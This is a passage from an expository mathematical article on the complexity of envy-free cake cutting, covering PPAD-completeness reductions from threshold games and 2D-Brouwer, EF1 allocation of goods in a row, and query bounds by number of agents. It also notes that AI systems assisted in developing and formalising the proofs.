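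The slots are thousands of units long, so every agent values every piece at nearly its length. In an approximately envy-free division, the pieces therefore have similar lengths, and the i-th piece contains the bonuses of the i-th slot. Let ℓᵢ be the length of the i-th piece, and let next(i) be the slot after i on the cycle. The following argument works for every assignment of pieces to agents:

1. Agent i values the i-th piece at its length plus 3, and the same goes for piece next(i). Any other piece is worth only its length.
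2. If agent i envies nobody, the piece that agent i receives is at least as long as both of these pieces.
3. Every piece goes to exactly one agent, so the lengths of the received pieces add up to ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N.
4. The sum of the larger of ℓᵢ and ℓ_next(i), over all agents, is therefore at most the sum of the ℓᵢ. This is possible only if ℓ_next(i) never exceeds ℓᵢ.
5. So the lengths never increase along the cycle. Since the cycle returns to its start, they are all equal.

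If each agent may have envy up to η, the increases along the cycle add up to at most Nη, so no two lengths differ by more than Nη. The argument needs the second preferred slot, because if agents had a bonus only in their own slots and everyone received their own slot, step 2 would give only ℓᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ.

To encode a problem, Kawase and colleagues adjust the bonuses so that the argument applies to each piece's length plus an extra number, instead of to its length alone. The extra number is zero for some pieces. These sums all come out nearly equal, so a piece with a large extra number has to be short.

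### Threshold games

Kawase and colleagues reduce from threshold games rather than from the planar grid. Papadimitriou and Binghui Peng introduced these games in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (2021) as an intermediate problem. The players are the vertices of a directed graph, and each player v chooses a number zᵥ between 0 and 1. Player v prefers 1 if the numbers chosen by the players with an edge to v sum to less than 1/2, prefers 0 if they sum to more than 1/2, and is indifferent if they sum to exactly 1/2. In a δ-approximate equilibrium, zᵥ must be at least 1 − δ if this sum is below 1/2 − δ, and at most δ if it is above 1/2 + δ.

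Three players form a ring, with edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. If z₁ were above 1/2, player 2 would choose 0, player 3 would choose 1, and player 1 would have to choose 0, a contradiction. If z₁ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would give z₁ = 1, also a contradiction. By symmetry, all three players choose 1/2 in the only exact equilibrium.

A player with one incoming edge acts as a NOT gate, and a player with two incoming edges acts as a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. Deligkas and colleagues use such players to simulate Pure-Circuit, which proves hardness for every constant δ below 1/6. The NOR gate works only if δ < 1/6, because two inputs that both count as 0 can add up to 2δ, and this sum must stay below 1/2 − δ. At δ = 1/6 the problem becomes easy. Their algorithm gives every player a number of at least 1/6, so the inputs of a player with two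 or more incoming edges sum to at least 1/3, which is 1/2 − 1/6, and that player may choose 1/6. The other players have at most one incoming edge and are easy to handle one by one.

### From a threshold game to a cake

For a game with s players, the cake is divided among N = 32(s + 1)² agents. Each player v has its own cut and a set Sᵥ of 32(s + 1) pieces. An interval of length 1 near the cut's usual position carries a bonus for only two agents, those whose slots lie on either side of the cut. The number zᵥ is the length of the part of this interval to the left of the cut.

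The cycle visits the pieces of Sᵥ one after another. It enters the set from the slot to the right of v's cut and leaves it from the slot to the left. With slightly different bonuses for these two agents, the values work out as follows:

| Agent | Bonus on the piece in the own slot | Bonus on the next piece of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| where the cycle enters Sᵥ | 3 − zᵥ | 3 |
| where the cycle leaves Sᵥ | 5/2 + zᵥ | 5/2 |
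| all others | 3 | 3 |

The bonus rises by zᵥ where the cycle enters Sᵥ and falls by zᵥ where it leaves. The equal-price argument therefore applies if the price of a piece is its length plus zᵥ for pieces in Sᵥ, and just its length for pieces in no set. So every piece in Sᵥ is about zᵥ shorter than a piece in no set.

The edges of the game determine where the pieces of each set lie on the cake. If the game has an edge from v to u, the part of the cake before u's cut contains 12 more pieces of Sᵥ than an even spread would put there. Without that edge, it contains exactly the even share. Player u's cut therefore lies to the left of its slot boundary by 12 times the sum that player u sees. Player u's bonus interval runs from 6.5 to 5.5 units left of that boundary. If the sum is at most 11/24, the cut is to the right of the interval and zᵤ = 1. If the sum is at least 13/24, the cut is to the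 left of the interval and zᵤ = 0.

For the ring of three players, N is 512 and each slot is 20,480 units long. The 256 pieces before player 2's cut include 76 from player 1's set and 64 from each of the other two sets. If z₁ = 1/2, the 12 extra pieces move the cut left by 6 units, to the middle of its interval, so z₂ = 1/2 as well.

With ε = 1/(8000N⁴), the errors in the prices move each of these cuts by at most 1/100, so any ε-envy-free division gives a 1/12-approximate equilibrium. The hardness holds even when every density takes only two values, one twice the other, and has at most six breakpoints. Finding an exactly envy-free division is also PPAD-complete. It is PPAD-hard because every exact solution is also an approximate one, and membership in PPAD was already known for densities of this kind.

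Because 1/ε is only polynomially large, the theorem rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. For constant ε, however, these instances can be solved in polynomial time. The densities are below 2 when the cake has length 1, so with at least 2/ε agents, equal slices are worth at most ε each and no agent's envy exceeds ε. With fewer agents, an exhaustive search over a fine grid of cuts takes polynomial time. For additive agents with arbitrary densities, the complexity is unknown for constant ε up to 1/4.

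### Goods in a row

A similar problem arises when the cake consists of separate goods in a row, such as time slots, and each agent must receive a block of consecutive goods. If two agents want a single good, one of them must go without, so the usual goal is weaker than envy-freeness. A division is envy-free up to c goods (EFc) if any envy disappears after removing at most c goods from the envied block. Igarashi proved in *How to Cut a Discrete Cake Fairly* that an EF1 division exists for any number of agents with monotone valuations.

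The proof did not give a fast way to find such a division. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui had shown in *Contiguous Allocation of Indivisible Items on a Path* (2024) that deciding whether an EF1 division exists is NP-hard if the order of the agents is fixed, but they left open the search problem with a free order. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (June 2026) still listed the corresponding question for EF2 as open and suggested that a closely related problem might be PPAD-complete.

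The cake theorem settled these questions. For each agent, Kawase and colleagues place k goods, valued only by that agent, on the cake at the points where the agent's F equals 1/(2k), 3/(2k), 5/(2k) and so on. The share of an agent's goods in a block differs from the value of the corresponding piece of cake by at most 1/k. An EFc division of the goods therefore gives a division of the cake with envy at most (c + 2)/k. For c = 1 and ε = 0.01, 300 goods per agent are enough.

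This step works because 1/ε is only polynomially large. An exponentially small ε would require exponentially many goods. Finding an EFc division is therefore PPAD-complete for every fixed c ≥ 1, and even when c grows like a fixed power below 1 of the number of goods, such as the square root. The results also hold for chores, which the agents want to avoid.

### Why a fixed number of agents needs circuits

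In these hard instances, the number of agents grows with the size of the game. This is unavoidable if the input lists all the breakpoints and heights of the densities, because an algorithm by Alijani and colleagues then finds an exact solution in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. It tries every way to place the cuts between neighbouring breakpoints and every assignment of pieces to agents. For each combination, all values are linear in the positions of the cuts, so a linear program can find an envy-free division if one exists. With three agents and six breakpoints each, there are at most 19 intervals between breakpoints, so there are at most 190 ways to place two cuts and 190 × 6 = 1,140 linear programs to solve.

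A problem with a fixed number of agents can therefore be hard only if the densities are too long to list. Mackenzie and Suzuki describe them succinctly, like the colouring in 2D-Brouwer. A small piecewise-linear circuit computes F(t) for any point t, even though F can have exponentially many breakpoints. In this model, they proved in November 2026 that finding an ε-envy-free division is PPAD-complete for every fixed number of additive agents from thirteen upwards.

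The hardness proofs reduce from 2D-Brouwer. A grid point in that problem has only two coordinates, which need exponentially fine accuracy, so the problem suits a cake with a few cuts whose exact positions matter. Threshold games instead have many variables, each needing only constant accuracy.

### From colours to compatible directions

Mackenzie and Suzuki first replace the three colours with directions, so that neighbouring points never get opposite ones. They attach the usual vectors (−1, −1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) to colours 0, 1 and 2, cut each unit square along a diagonal, and extend the vectors linearly across the two triangles. They then overlay a grid 100 times finer. A point of the fine grid gets the label 0 if both coordinates of its vector are at most 1/10 in absolute value. Otherwise, its label is a unit step right, left, up or down, along the coordinate with the larger absolute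 value.

For example, along a grid edge from a vertex of colour 1 to one of colour 0, the vector at a fraction t of the way is (1 − 2t, −t). The label is right for the first third of the edge and then down, until down and left tie at the far end, where the vector is (−1, −1). The labels therefore turn gradually instead of jumping from right to left.

Within a fine square, each coordinate of the vector changes by at most 0.04, but two opposite labels would require a change of more than 0.2. So no fine square has both right and left among its labels, or both up and down. The label 0 appears only in three-coloured squares of the original grid, because in a square with only two colours some coordinate of the vector is at least 1/3 in absolute value. We now need to find a fine square with a 0 at one of its corners. Let m be the number of fine squares along each side, which is 300 for the 4 by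 4 grid.

### Three addresses for one point

Two cuts store a point (u, v) of the fine grid. One is displaced from its slot boundary in proportion to u, and the other in proportion to v. But the valuations can only compute functions of a single cut, so they cannot look up a label directly from u and v. Mackenzie and Suzuki therefore write the rows of the label table one after another on a line. The label in column s of row r has address (m + 1)r + s, and a further cut can be displaced in proportion to this address.

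Finding the address of a point between two rows would require rounding v to a whole row number. The same difficulty causes the poorly positioned points in Mehta's reduction, which uses 16 samples to overcome it. Here three samples are enough. As v rises from j to j + 1, the first sample's row number rises from j to j + 1 during the first third of the interval, the second sample's during the middle third, and the third sample's during the last third, so at most one row number is fractional for any v.

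Take m = 300 and the point (41.2, 6.5):

| Sample | Row number | Address | Where the address lies in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2148.2 | row 7, between columns 41 and 42 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1997.7 | row 6, between columns 191 and 192 |
| 3 | 6 | 1847.2 | row 6, between columns 41 and 42 |

The first and third samples give averages of labels at corners of the square that contains the point. The second gives labels from an unrelated part of the grid.

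Each sample contributes a step of length at most δ. Suppose no corner of the fine square has the label 0. Then its labels use at most one horizontal and one vertical direction, say right and up. In each reliable sample, the rightward and upward movements sum to δ, so the two reliable samples contribute 2δ in total. The unreliable sample can cancel at most δ of this, so the point moves by at least δ/2 either to the right or up.

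Near the edge of the grid, clipping could cancel any part of the movement that points outwards. The labels on the boundary never point outwards, so the loss is small, and Mackenzie and Suzuki still find a movement of at least 0.47δ in one coordinate. So if both coordinates move by at most δ/100, some corner must have the label 0.

### What the thirteen slots do

The cake has thirteen slots and twelve cuts. As in the construction of Kawase and colleagues, each agent prefers two slots, its own and the next one on a single cycle. The bonuses are now so large that every agent must receive one of these two slots. If one agent takes the next slot, that slot's own agent must also take the next one, and so on. So either all agents receive their own slots or all receive the next ones. In both cases, the envy comparisons around the cycle force the thirteen prices to be nearly equal.

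The price of a piece is again a part that depends on its length plus an extra charge. Kawase and colleagues control how far a cut moves by the number of pieces they place before it, which takes many agents. Mackenzie and Suzuki need only a few slots because they give the slots different weights and allow both positive charges, which shorten a piece, and negative charges, which lengthen it.

Seven of the twelve cuts are marked, which means that the valuations compute something from their positions. Let X and Y be the stored coordinates, and let S₀ and S₁ be the row parts of the first two addresses, all in suitable units. Up to small errors, the equal prices put the marked cuts in these positions:

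| Marked cut | Displacement from its slot boundary | Computed from this displacement |
|---|---|---|
| first | X plus the horizontal parts of the three steps | X |
| second | Y plus the vertical parts of the three steps | Y |
| third | Y | S₀ |
| fourth | Y | S₁ |
| fifth | X + S₀ | step at the first address |
| sixth | X + S₁ | step at the second address |
| seventh | X + Y − S₀ − S₁ | step at the third address |

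The last row uses the fact that the row parts of the three addresses add up to Y, so the third part does not need its own cut. In the first row, X appears on both sides. It is the displacement of the first cut, clipped to the range of legal coordinates, and that displacement is X plus three horizontal steps. Adding these steps to X and clipping the result must therefore leave X almost unchanged. The second row gives the corresponding equation for Y, and the two equations together are the fixed-point condition of the earlier reductions.

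A number computed at a cut can affect an agent's comparison between two preferred slots only if one of these slots touches the cut. Along the cycle, the charge from this cut can therefore change only at the two slots next to it. The charge has one value at each of these slots and one on each of the two stretches of the cycle between them. Since the cycle doesn't follow the order of the slots on the cake, each stretch consists of slots scattered across the cake. With a suitable cycle, the charges before every marked cut add up to the amounts in the table. No number is computed at the five unmarked cuts, but the slots between them also have charges and weights that help to balance the sums.

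The steps have to be extremely short, so δ is τ/10⁸, where τ is the distance between neighbouring addresses. The label table then changes an agent's density only slightly, so the density stays positive and F increases, as required. The steps also move the cuts that hold the addresses, but by far less than τ, so the valuations still use almost the right entries. According to the paper's bounds, all these errors change the feedback equations by less than 0.0002δ, well below the permitted δ/100.

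### Small circuits and decoding

The label table has (m + 1)² entries, so the circuit for F has to compute them as needed, including the averages between neighbouring addresses. Extracting the bits of an address with steep ramps, as Mehta does, would produce meaningless values near whole numbers. Mackenzie and Suzuki avoid this by using separate copies of the label circuit for even and odd addresses. At position 5.3, the odd copy handles address 5 with every bit multiplied by a weight of 0.7, and the even copy handles address 6 with every bit multiplied by a weight of 0.3. The copies simulate the logic gates as in Mehta's circuit, except that NOT turns a value x into z − x in a copy with weight z. The sum of the two outputs is the exact weighted average. A copy switches to a new address only when its weight, and therefore every value in it, is 0, so the output does not jump.

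To decode a division, one measures the displacements of the first two marked cuts, clips and rescales them to obtain (u, v), and checks the four corners of the fine square containing this point. One of these corners has the label 0, and the original square around it has all three colours. This works for every ε-envy-free division, regardless of which agent receives which piece, if ε is at most a small constant times m⁻⁴. For a grid with 2¹⁰⁰ points on each side, m⁻⁴ is about 4 × 10⁻¹²⁹. No method that takes 1/ε steps can reach this accuracy, even though the number itself is easy to write down.

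To include more agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki split a slot that touches no marked cut into several smaller ones, which leaves the equations intact.

### From five agents to thirteen

In June 2026, Hollender and colleagues described the problem as open for five or more agents with monotone valuations. Mackenzie and Suzuki have since settled whether it is easy or hard for every fixed number of agents except six.

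The five-agent algorithm divides the cake into pieces L, P, U, M and R, from left to right. Two of the four cuts can move freely. The algorithm chooses the other two so that P and U can go to two different agents who like them best, while each of the other three agents has a favourite among L, M and R. It then searches for a position of the free cuts where these three agents can have different favourites. The differences between demand and supply for L, M and R add up to zero, so they describe a point in a plane. As the free cuts move around the edge of their range, this point goes once around the origin, so the halving method for planar colourings applies.

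Moving a cut along a dividing line improves one of the three pieces, worsens another and leaves the third unchanged. Each agent's preferences therefore change only a few times along the line, so the algorithm does not have to check every position. The proof also compares all five agents' favourites among L, M and R. Five agents cannot split evenly among three pieces, as six could, so at least one piece is the favourite of at most one agent. This keeps the demand on one side of the centre between changes in preference.

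For seven agents, Mackenzie and Suzuki reduce from the Jordan Curve problem. As in the proof for three non-monotone agents, two cuts represent times on the two curves, but here equal prices force the curves to meet. Each curve depends on a single time, so the valuations can compute its position from one cut. They don't need addresses or row numbers, so seven slots are enough, but the reduction proves only UEOPL-hardness.

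The same construction gives a lower bound on the number of Robertson–Webb queries, which ask an agent either for the value of a piece or for the point where a piece starting at a given place reaches a given value. Mackenzie and Suzuki hide a path with N vertices in curves that take about N³ steps. Each query reveals only a constant number of vertices, and finding the end of the path takes at least N − 1 probes. An ε of about 1/N³ is small enough that every solution reveals the end, so the number of queries must grow at least as fast as ε^(−1/3). The bound also holds for randomised algorithms that succeed with probability at least 2/3.

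| Additive agents | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary | Computation with succinct valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (exact solution) | – | polynomial time |
| 3 or 4 | log(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | polynomial time |
| 5 | log²(1/ε) | log(1/ε) | polynomial time |
| 6 | 1/ε | log(1/ε) | open |
| 7 to 12 | 1/ε | ε^(−1/3) | UEOPL-hard, in PPAD |
| 13 or more | 1/ε | ε^(−1/3) | PPAD-complete |

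The query bounds for three or more agents leave out constant factors. For ε = 10⁻³⁰, log²(1/ε) is about 10⁴ with base-2 logarithms, while ε^(−1/3) is 10¹⁰.

OpenAI's ChatGPT produced the first version of the reduction by Kawase and colleagues, who then corrected and simplified it. Mackenzie and Suzuki directed OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude in developing their proofs. A formalisation of their paper in the proof checker Lean covers the deterministic query bounds and the hardness constructions for circuit valuations, but not the polynomial running time for five agents or the bound for randomised algorithms.

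With six agents, the best known algorithm is still exhaustive search, and no hardness result applies. With seven to twelve agents, a polynomial-time algorithm would imply one for every problem in UEOPL, but nobody knows whether the problem is PPAD-hard.
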